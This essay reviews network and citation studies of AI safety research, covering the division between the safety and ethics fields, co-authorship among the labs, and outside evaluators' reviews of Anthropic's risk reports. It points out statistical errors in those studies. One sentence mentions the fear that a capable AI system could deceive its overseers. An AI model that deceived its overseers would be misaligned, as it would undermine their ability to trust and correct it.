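People cite papers for different reasons, which a plain citation count doesn't distinguish. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which examines how interpretability research has influenced the study of language processing, built a citation network of 185,384 papers and recorded whether each citation gave background, used a method or compared results. A comparison of results is good evidence that the citing author studied the earlier finding, but an author may have simply copied a background citation from someone else's reference list.

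Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, score whole papers on how seriously they engage with a neighbouring field. A paper that cites the other field in passing gets 2 out of 4, while one devoted to attacking that field's positions can get a 4. For a bandit model, the attack may be better evidence of a link than the passing citation, since the model represents only whether a researcher has seen the other side's results.

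Citations also lag behind the spread of information. Suppose Ana posts a preprint in January and Ben reads it in February. Ben runs experiments until August, posts a paper citing hers in September and publishes it at a conference the following May. A map of preprints shows no tie between them until September, and a map of conference papers shows none until May. If Ben instead drops the project after reading the preprint, no tie ever appears. This is a serious gap for studying the Zollman effect, because the model is about researchers who abandon an option after seeing discouraging results.

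### Citing colleagues and strangers

If researchers mostly cited their own collaborators, a citation network would add little to a co-authorship network. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011), in *A small world of citations*, tested this with 2.6 million papers and 50 million references from eight specialties. They sorted references into four groups according to how close the cited authors were to the citing ones:

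- self-citations, where the two papers share an author;
- citations of recent co-authors, people who had written with one of the citing authors within two years;
- citations of those co-authors' own co-authors;
- distant citations, which cover everyone else.

Self-citations made up about 20 per cent of references in the natural and medical sciences and 10 per cent in the social sciences and history. (The study's abstract reverses these two figures.) Citations of co-authors were common in astronomy, where papers often have many authors. They hardly occurred in economics, sociology and history, mainly because researchers in those fields had few co-authors to cite.

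Wallace and colleagues then asked whether authors cite people close to them more often than chance would predict. In a specialty with 50,000 authors, for example, a paper might cite 30 others with three authors each, and its writers might have ten recent co-authors between them. If its references were chosen at random, the expected number by those co-authors would be 30 × 3 × 10 / 50,000 = 0.018. A single such reference is therefore about 56 times the chance level.

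By this measure, biochemists between 1986 and 1995 cited their co-authors 155 times as often as chance and their co-authors' co-authors 16 times as often. For sociologists, the figures were 35 and 3. As the example shows, ratios this high can come from a handful of references. They also don't prove favouritism. The null model is random choice from a whole specialty, which is easy to exceed because people who write together tend to work on the same narrow topic and would often cite each other even if they cared only about relevance. Wallace and colleagues note that high values are typical of a large field with many groups working on largely independent topics.

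They also point out that two groups not connected through co-authorship can still cite each other. A gap in AI safety's co-authorship network would therefore be weak evidence that results do not cross it. It is uncertain how well the numbers apply to AI safety, because none of the eight specialties is computer science and the data end in 2008.

### The missing density figure

No study appears to have published the density or clustering of a citation network limited to AI safety. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* used citations to collect its papers but reported neither figure. A reader of *What holds AI safety together*, a co-authorship study posted on LessWrong, suggested citation analysis as its natural complement.

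In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) come closest to mapping citation clusters in AI safety research. They collected 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and connected those that cite the same sources, a method known as bibliographic coupling. A shared source counts for less if many documents cite it. If two documents share two sources, one cited by 100 documents and the other by four, the strength of their connection is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26.

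The method produced ten relevant clusters, including one on AI. The AI cluster shares many references with the field's founding texts, and all ten clusters overlap at least slightly in what they cite. However, Jehn and colleagues had first removed every document that shared no references with the main group, and restored only a few after checking them by hand, so the most isolated work could hardly have affected the result. People can also cite the same literature without reading each other's work.

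A density figure for AI safety would be easy to misread because density depends on the size of the network. A paper can cite only earlier ones, so each pair of papers allows one citation, and a network of n papers with m citations has a density of 2m/(n(n − 1)). *Mapping the Intellectual Landscape of Digital Social Networks* (2025) reports a density of 0.0021 for 1,859 papers, with an average clustering of 0.14, and interprets the low density as a sign of fragmentation. *Academic Literature Recommendation in Large-scale Citation Networks Enhanced by Large Language Models* (2025) reports a density of 0.00006 for 190,381 papers in statistics. The average statistics paper cites 5.7 others in its network, compared with 2.0 in the first network, but the statistics network has a lower density because it is about a hundred times larger.

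In AI safety, the choice of corpus boundary would also change the network's density. If every paper cited ten others in the collection, density would be about 0.03 for the 608 documents from Scopus and 0.0004 for ETO's 56,000 articles. It would be more informative to measure the share of citations that cross between clusters and compare it with a null model that keeps the number of citations each paper makes and receives.

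## The split between AI safety and AI ethics papers

Nobody has published such a comparison for citations within AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) makes a similar comparison for co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics.

AI ethics deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that discriminates against women, and with who should be held responsible for them. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety share many concerns but often get on badly. According to Roytburg and Miller, some people in ethics argue that worrying about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, while some engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training.

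### Choosing and labelling the papers

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers, the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They reduced the collection in two steps:

1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "interpretability", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". This left 11,831.
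2. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and decided whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. The true rates are probably lower, because the test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The keywords also matched many papers they should not have, so Roytburg and Miller added the second step. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113, which is a good result. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a "Cohen's kappa" of 0.925, but that figure is 111 out of 120, without the correction for chance agreement that kappa includes.

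Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. They classified papers that scored 1 as safety, papers that scored 0 as ethics, and the rest as mixed. For example, a paper with five fairness terms and one mention of interpretability scores 1/6 and is mixed. They scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

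| | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Ethics only | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

The author network contains only the people in the last column. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with a single paper because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse and made its homophily depend on how many one-time authors each field had.

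Of the remaining authors, 51 per cent are mixed, which is surprising for two supposedly separate fields. If every author's papers were drawn at random from the 6,442, the chance that two papers would both be safety-only is 0.446², or 0.20, and the chance that both would be ethics-only is 0.459², or 0.21. The other 59 per cent of authors with two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher among authors with more papers. The observed share is lower, though not dramatically, which shows some specialisation.

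The choice of conferences also affects who appears in the network. Two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness, AIES and FAccT, supplied 1,349 of the papers. The nearest equivalent for safety, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. Roytburg and Miller also left out forum posts and preprints, so their safety authors are mostly people who publish at general AI conferences. They excluded preprints because many would have duplicated conference papers, and finding the rest would have required following ties from papers already found. That would have biased a study of ties, and the same bias affects Corm's database.

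### Joint papers instead of citations

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citation because co-authors have to engage fully with each other's work, while a citation may mean very little. This choice is reasonable for measuring collaboration, but less helpful for a bandit model, because people can see each other's results without writing together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still cross between the two fields.

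At least one later paper misses this distinction. Roytburg and Miller did not measure citations, but Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, cite their study as an investigation of citation patterns that found high "citation homophily". They use it to support separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research.

### What the 83.1 per cent measures

The main result is that 83.1 per cent of ties in the author network join members of the same field. The separate figures are 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both, rather than between them, because of how the ties are counted.

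A tie between a safety author and an ethics author is counted in both fields' separate figures but only once in the total, so the overall share of internal ties is higher than either field's own share. If 73.5 per cent of the safety field's ties and 68.2 per cent of the ethics field's ties are internal, then for every tie that crosses between the fields there are about 2.77 internal safety ties (0.735/0.265) and 2.14 internal ethics ties (0.682/0.318). That makes about 4.91 internal ties for each crossing tie, so 83.1 per cent of all ties (4.91/5.91) are internal.

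This count includes only two groups. The same formula also reproduces, to within rounding, the totals Roytburg and Miller give after removing 100, 200, 300 and 400 authors, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is unclear what happened to the 2,328 mixed authors.

The homophily calculation can't just have left out the mixed authors. An author counts as safety-only if all of their papers are safety-only, and as ethics-only if all of their papers are ethics-only. A paper by one of each would have to be both safety-only and ethics-only, which is impossible, so there would be no ties between the two groups and homophily would be exactly 100 per cent. The calculation must have used different labels from the ones in the table. Perhaps it placed each mixed author in the field where they had more keywords, but Roytburg and Miller don't describe such a step. The 83.1 per cent therefore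 cannot be, as they describe it, the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

Roytburg and Miller used two null models to estimate how much homophily would arise by chance. The first kept the network and assigned the labels to authors at random. The second rewired the ties but kept each author's label and number of ties. Observed homophily was significantly higher than in either model, but they do not report the null models' values. If the two groups were the same size, both models would give about 50 per cent.

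That test is too easy to pass, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as their ties. Suppose Ana and Ben write one paper together and one each with other people, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each author gets the label of their two papers, or either label at random if the papers differ. If the joint paper is about safety, Ana and Ben each have a 3/4 chance of being labelled safety. They get the same label with probability 9/16 + 1/16, or 62.5 per cent, even though neither prefers co-authors from their own field. If they write both papers together, the probability rises to 75 per cent. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

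Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are tied if they share an author. This network avoids the problem because a paper's label depends on its own wording, and a safety paper can share an author with an ethics paper. Homophily in this network was 71.2 per cent, against about 50 per cent for randomly assigned labels. This is probably the best single figure in the study. It shows a real division, but 29 per cent of the ties between single-field papers cross it. Prolific authors strongly influence the figure, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 ties among them.

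### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between safety and ethics depends on a small number of brokers. They found the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors through the co-authorship network, and counted how many passed through the authors with the most ties. The top 1 per cent, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the paths.

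The null models change how to interpret this figure. The table gives the share of cross-field paths that run through top authors, before and after removing the best-connected people from the network.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: observed | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired ties | Top 5%: observed | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
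| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1 per cent of authors, 46 people, carry 58 per cent of the paths between safety and ethics authors. When the labels are shuffled, so that the two groups are random, the top 1 per cent still carry 52.9 per cent. These 46 people have written with so many others that they are on most of the routes between any two sets of authors. The actual division between safety and ethics accounts for only the remaining 5 points, a small but statistically significant difference. When the co-authorship ties are rewired, the share is 38.3 per cent, so a large part of the concentration would appear in any network where a few people have far more co-authors than the rest.

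Roytburg and Miller write that removing the top authors makes connectivity fall much faster than in the null models, and that after 100 removals the paths controlled by the top 1 per cent "vanish entirely". The number of paths they control does fall to zero, but it also does so in both null models, probably because the top 1 per cent is about 46 people and all of them are gone once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. A zero means that the remaining paths run through other people.

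The result does not mean that no paths remain between the two communities, although readers have understandably taken it that way. In *Closing the Gap*, a Substack post about the study, bradleclerc writes that connectivity between them drops to zero without the top 1 per cent of bridge authors. The table does not support this claim because it does not show how many safety and ethics authors could still reach each other after the removals.

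The observed share for the top 5 per cent falls by 37 points over 200 removals, less than with shuffled labels (39 points) or rewired ties (59 points). Only the first step for the top 1 per cent matches the described speed of the fall, and after that step the observed figure does not differ significantly from the one for shuffled labels.

The abstract also mistakenly attributes more than 85 per cent of bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the 5 per cent in the table refers to authors. The error remains in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026.

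The change in homophily is better evidence for brokerage. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties, about 9 per cent of the network, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. That means the number of ties within a field for each tie between the fields rose from about five to nearly ten. Well-connected authors seem to supply a disproportionate share of the contact between the fields. This may be mostly because people who write more papers have more chances to write one in each field, rather than because of a talent for bridging.

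### How many steps apart

The last test counts how many authors can reach each other in a given number of steps, where one step is one co-authorship tie.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise the cross-field figure at five steps, which is 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. They take this as confirmation of the schism. But at five steps an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. This would be very odd if the fields were two separate camps, but it makes more sense if ethics researchers form many small groups, some of which connect to each other only through people who also publish on safety.

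The comparison with 21.5 per cent probably overstates the gap as well. If shuffling assigns the "safety" and "ethics" labels to some mixed authors, the comparison includes people who tend to have more papers and so more ties. The average for all pairs of specialists, calculated from the numbers of single-field authors in the first table, is about 18.6 per cent, and cross-field pairs are less than 2 points below that.

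The separation is clearer at three steps, where cross-field pairs are the least connected of the three kinds. This range is also more relevant to how results spread, because people may hear about unpublished work from a co-author's co-author but are unlikely to hear about it from someone five steps away. By seven steps, cross-field pairs differ from the average for within-field pairs by 1 point, and the difference is no longer significant.

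### Reading the papers for engagement

Two fields could follow each other's work closely without writing papers together, so counting joint papers can miss contact between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of contact in the texts of 3,555 papers, about half on safety and half on ethics.

The safety half builds on *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review. In November 2023 they searched two databases of published research for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and does not have to centre on existential risk. The newer collection also draws on organisations closer to that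 concern, such as the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. For engagement, a paper that never addresses the other field as a field gets a 1, one in which the other field's positions are a major theme gets a 3, and one mainly about those positions gets a 4. Integration measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper that works entirely within one field gets a 1, one that uses topics from both but keeps them separate gets a 2, one that argues their concerns are connected gets a 3, and one that builds a joint method or framework gets a 4. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so there are four combinations of high and low scores.

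| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Altogether, 95.4 per cent of papers were disengaged. The counts add up to 3,536 because 19 papers had no full text available.

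Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores by hand for 272 papers: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random ones from the disengaged majority. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, since people who have just read an argument for a score are more likely to accept it.

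Errors of this kind would hardly change the main result. Each disengaged paper in the sample of 100 stands for about 34 in the collection, so if the model had wrongly classed three papers as disengaged, the disengaged share would fall from 95.4 to roughly 92.5 per cent. The definition of engagement matters much more. Under the model's instructions, using the other field's concepts or methods does not in itself count as engagement, so an ethics paper that tests a safety technique in detail scores 1 if it never discusses AI safety as a field. Writing such a paper requires reading safety research, so for a bandit model the paper is good evidence of a link.

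The same study also used the language model to check whether each paper refers to the other field or its literature at all, a simpler measure that is closer to the input the models require. About 25 per cent of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers do. Most of these references are superficial, but they show that a good part of each field knows something of the other's work. About 5 per cent of papers discuss the other field seriously.

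Low engagement is also to be expected in a technical literature. Researchers who develop a method for training a classifier on mislabelled images have little reason to discuss the positions of AI ethicists. About one in eight disengaged papers deals with noise and outliers, and one in five with robustness to attacks and unusual inputs. The 95.4 per cent would be easier to interpret beside the same figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

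Of the ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5 per cent confront the other field, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that mention ethics. One ethics paper, for example, calls fears about losing control of AI premature because they presuppose that the systems work.

### Shared topics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, shifts in data, malicious use and how to explain models' decisions. Their approaches often differ. For example, when a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers usually ask whether it still performs well, while ethics researchers usually ask whether it is still fair.

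Direct discussion between the fields covers a much narrower range of topics. Researchers in the two fields mostly argue about value alignment, the problem of deciding what goals an AI system should have and getting it to pursue them, and discuss each other's technical results far less. About 25 per cent of bridging papers and 38 per cent of confrontational papers deal with learning rewards or preferences, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers is about robustness to attack.

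The split could do harm, because a technique that helps with one problem can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and a proof that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. Researchers who read only their own field could easily miss results like these.

The fields show signs of growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper into a vector, as Kirchner and colleagues did for forum posts, and compared the two collections year by year. Average similarity rose, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. The researchers suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same. A shared shift towards studying language models would probably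 also make the papers more similar. Similar wording is weak evidence of contact between the fields, so the trend doesn't show that safety researchers have begun to read more ethics.

### Whether to close the gap

Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to merge much of their work. They propose shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model both resists manipulation and treats groups fairly. They also recommend joint conference sessions with mixed review panels, and research that combines methods, such as using safety researchers' interpretability tools to look for bias. They think separate fields give governments incomplete advice. As evidence, they cite an international report on AI safety, which largely neglected bias, and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics, which offered few technical solutions.

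These proposals may be sensible, but the network data do little to support them. The data show that the fields are partly separate, but whether they would achieve more together depends on how compatible their aims are. Jha and colleagues call the proposals premature for this reason, because they think the fields' aims sometimes conflict. If language models invented facts less often, they would spread less misinformation, as many ethics researchers want. But the models would also be more competent, which may worry safety researchers who fear that a capable system could deceive its overseers.

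Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also favour bridging the two fields, but only on selected problems. They argue that some disagreements between the fields reflect different values that a healthy field should preserve, and that careless bridging could turn these disagreements into a false consensus. They accept that the fields may sometimes do more good by confronting or even ignoring each other than by reaching a compromise that weakens regulation.

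Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's case for some separation resembles the argument from Zollman's model, where limited contact protects a range of opinions. But Zollman's argument relies on transient diversity, which has to fade once the evidence is in, so the two groups must be testing rival answers to the same question. Much of safety and ethics research probably doesn't meet that condition. A disagreement about whether present injustice or future catastrophe deserves more attention is partly about values, so no number of experiments would resolve it. The case for some separation could therefore hold even if the Zollman effect never occurs in real science.

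## Co-authorship in 200 core papers and the separation of the labs

Roytburg and Miller's network covers conference papers, but the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called the labs, release much of their research as preprints or on their own websites. Anna Thieser and another social science doctoral student at Columbia University built a smaller network that includes the labs. For their LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together*, they mapped 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

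The students found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a lot but are "surprisingly insular", while universities are more central. They compare AI safety to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but stay independent. They posted the maps partly to get help finding errors in the list of papers and promised an updated version, so all their figures are provisional.

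### Choosing the canon

The students wanted to collect the papers that people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers and found others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then compared their collection with four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard course syllabus, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

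The students also considered a keyword search, but feared that it would distort a field with such varied participants. That worry is fair, since the search for "AI safety" in Scopus returned a review of aircraft batteries. But choosing papers by reputation also affects the network, because a search for a prominent researcher's papers finds more papers by the same person, and each one gives that person more ties. Some of the connectedness on the maps, and some of the prominence of well-known academics, therefore comes from how the students collected the papers.

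### How one paper can make thousands of ties

A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 co-authorship ties, which is 45 for ten authors and 4,950 for 100. The 200 papers in this corpus have 1,815 distinct authors, so they average at least nine authors each; the average is higher if some people wrote several papers. If 199 of the papers had nine authors each, the last had 100, and no two people wrote together twice, the large paper would account for 41 per cent of all ties.

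To keep papers with many authors from dominating the map, the students gave each tie a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors. They call this Newman's weighting, but the formula that the physicist Mark Newman introduced in 2001 is 1/(n − 1), without the square root. It is based on the idea that authors divide their attention equally among their co-authors, so an author's ties from one paper always add up to 1. With the square root, they add up to 3 for a paper with ten authors and to almost 10 for a paper with 100.

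| Authors | Ties | Weight of each tie, students | Weight of each tie, Newman | Weight of the whole paper, students | Weight of the whole paper, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 497 | 50 |

Under Newman's formula, a paper's total weight is proportional to its number of authors, so a paper with 100 authors weighs ten times as much as a paper with ten. Under the students' formula, which uses a square root, it weighs 33 times as much, and without any weighting, 110 times. The students' formula removes much of the inflation but gives large papers more influence than Newman's does. It's hard to say which is closer to the truth, since nobody knows how many of the 4,950 pairs of authors on a 100-author paper have ever discussed their results.

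Neither formula changes who can reach whom. In finding the giant component, a tie with a weight of 0.01 counts the same as a tie with a weight of 1. Weights affect betweenness only if the researcher converts them into distances, so that a strong tie counts as a short one. Newman did this by taking the reciprocal of each weight. The students don't say whether they used weights for betweenness.

### What it takes to connect 95 per cent

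Over 95 per cent of the authors belong to one component, which the students take as a sign of "a generally densely connected community". But the size of a component is not evidence of density, since even a sparse ring forms a single component. The students report neither density nor clustering. If every paper had ten authors, the 200 papers would create at most 9,000 ties among about 1.65 million possible pairs, a density of roughly 0.005.

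It also takes surprisingly few shared authors to bring most of a corpus together. Consider a simpler network, in which two papers are tied if they have an author in common. If the ties fall at random and the average paper has c of them, the share S of papers in the giant component satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

For S to be 0.95, c only has to be about 3.2, which means that each paper shares an author with about three of the other 199 on average. Real ties concentrate within teams, so the required number is probably somewhat higher, but a collection that started from prominent researchers should easily reach it.

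A few papers with very many authors could also account for much of the result, because each puts all its authors into the same component. An easy way to check would be to remove the ten papers with the most authors and measure the component again.

### People with several affiliations

Fewer than 10 per cent of the authors have different affiliations on different papers, yet they make up over 60 per cent of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness centrality. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and industry, rather than leaving academia after graduate school. The students conclude that these people keep the network connected.

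The two percentages can't both be right if "above the 75th percentile" means a quarter of the authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 people, and 60 per cent of those is 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. The group above the 75th percentile must therefore have at most about 300 people.

The likely explanation is that more than three quarters of the authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. Anyone with only one paper in the corpus has a score of zero, because their co-authors are all directly tied to each other, so no shortest path runs through that person. The 75th percentile would then be zero, and everyone with a positive score would lie above it.

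This makes the 60 per cent much less striking. An author needs at least two papers in the corpus both to have a positive score and to list different affiliations on different papers. Suppose that 300 of the 1,815 authors had at least two papers and that 165 of these had changed affiliation. People who moved would be 9 per cent of all authors but 55 per cent of those who could have a positive score, even if moving had no effect on their position. It would be better to compare people who moved with people who wrote as many papers without moving. The students note that the pattern holds at every threshold they tried, but people at the top of the ranking tend to have the most papers, and so the most chances to list a new employer.

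Moving between companies can put someone in a central position. Suppose Ana writes a paper with nine colleagues at one company, changes jobs, and writes another with nine colleagues at a second company. If nobody else connects the two groups, Ana lies on the shortest path for all 81 pairs that have one person at each company. There are 153 pairs among the other 18 people, so her betweenness is 81/153, or 0.53. But the map would look the same if she had stopped speaking to her former colleagues when she left.

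### Why universities rank above the labs

The students also mapped the institutions. Two institutions have a tie if their researchers appear on the same paper. The tie's weight is ln(1 + ab), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A paper with five authors from each side gives a weight of 3.3, and a paper with nine from one side and one from the other gives 2.3. Again, 95.6 per cent of the network forms one component.

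Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have more papers than any other institution, but elite universities dominate the top of the ranking by eigenvector centrality. An institution's score on this measure is proportional to the sum of its partners' scores, so having well-connected partners raises it. A lab whose five partners work only with it will score lower than a university in the same network whose five partners also work with one another. A single paper by authors from 20 universities links all 20 to one another and raises all their scores.

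A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a lab is closed. Papers written entirely inside a lab add nothing to its score, which is presumably why the students read the low ranks as insularity. But a lab with 20 papers, five of them with outsiders, could have the same score as a university with five papers, all with outsiders. The share of each institution's papers that have an outside co-author would distinguish the two. That share would still need to be compared with a null model that accounts for size, because someone at a company with 50 safety researchers can find a suitable co-author among colleagues more easily than someone in a department with three.

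The students also report an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity compares the share of ties that join institutions of the same type with the share expected by chance:

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The coefficient is 0 when types mix at random and 1 when every tie stays within a type. With two types that had equal numbers of ties, 0.087 would mean that 54 per cent of ties stay within a type, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On the same scale, the 71.2 per cent homophily between safety and ethics papers would be about 0.42. The students do not define the types, but they appear to mean universities, companies and non-profit organisations.

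This low value fits their view that collaboration across institutions holds the field together, but it would also fit a field in which rival labs avoided each other. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote only with universities, all their ties would join different types of institution, which would lower assortativity even though no two labs worked together directly. On the map of individual authors, which includes collaboration inside each institution, academic and company researchers form distinct clusters.

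### Missing papers and fellowships

Several readers of the post thought that 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers. This reader expected that MATS, similar programmes and a few other organisations had together contributed to 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the corpus. If none overlapped with the existing 200, they would make up at least two thirds of the enlarged collection.

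Fellowships can also make universities look more central than they are. Suppose Ana, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, spends three months on a fellowship with a mentor from Anthropic. If their paper lists her university and the mentor's employer, the map shows a tie between the two, even though the university had no part in the project. The programme that brought them together does not appear. The paper would also make Anthropic look better connected to academia. Thieser's team agreed that this might explain part of the universities' centrality, and planned to check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or fellows.

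Another reader objected to selecting papers that a few communities treat as canonical, and compared the corpus with the roughly 5,000 papers that cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200. Thieser answered that every hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion, and asked which people or institutions would balance it. The students had considered adding citations, but could not find a convincing way to compare old papers with new ones, and thought a citation was more ambiguous than a joint paper.

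They plan to try a larger corpus and to compare AI safety with another area, perhaps research on making AI more capable or the design of blockchain systems. The comparison would be very useful because authors who change jobs may be just as central in any young field with a large industry. If so, we would learn little about AI safety in particular from their importance here.

### Citations in company-funded research

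Citations could show whether researchers at the labs use outsiders' work, but no study appears to have tested this for the labs' safety papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied AI research in general. They sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences by acknowledged funding (company, public or non-profit, or none) and concentrated on 2018 to 2022.

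Their insularity score is the share of a group's citations that go to papers in the same group, minus the average share that go to those papers across all three groups. If 14 per cent of the citations in company-funded papers go to other company-funded papers, and 11 per cent of the citations in each of the other two groups do, the average is 12 per cent and company-funded papers score 2 percentage points. Their real score was also 2 points. Because the average includes the company-funded papers themselves, this score means that the share of citations going to company-funded papers is 3 points higher in company-funded papers than in the other two groups.

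The abstract describes company-funded research as more insular than unfunded research, but the results section doesn't support this. Papers with public funding and papers with no funding both scored higher than company-funded papers for citing their own kind. These scores don't prove that company-funded research is the most open, though. Only about a tenth of the papers had company funding, while about half had public or non-profit funding, so a 3-point difference is a larger relative preference when the cited work is company-funded. The calculation also seems to include self-citations, which count as citing the same kind of paper whenever a team keeps the same funder.

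The study is only a rough guide to the labs. It counts a university paper supported by a Google grant as company-funded, and its conference sample excludes reports that OpenAI publishes only on its website. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI mostly publishes through its own channels. They found that the company-funded share of conference papers fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, and suspect that companies were moving to their own channels.

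Companies' conference papers reach many outsiders. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for unfunded papers. If the labs are isolated from the rest of AI safety, their unpublished research is the more likely cause.

### What the labs withhold

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead lets outside evaluators see much of this information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

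METR's reviews that autumn show how much the public version can leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

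Anthropic withheld far more from a companion study published on the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

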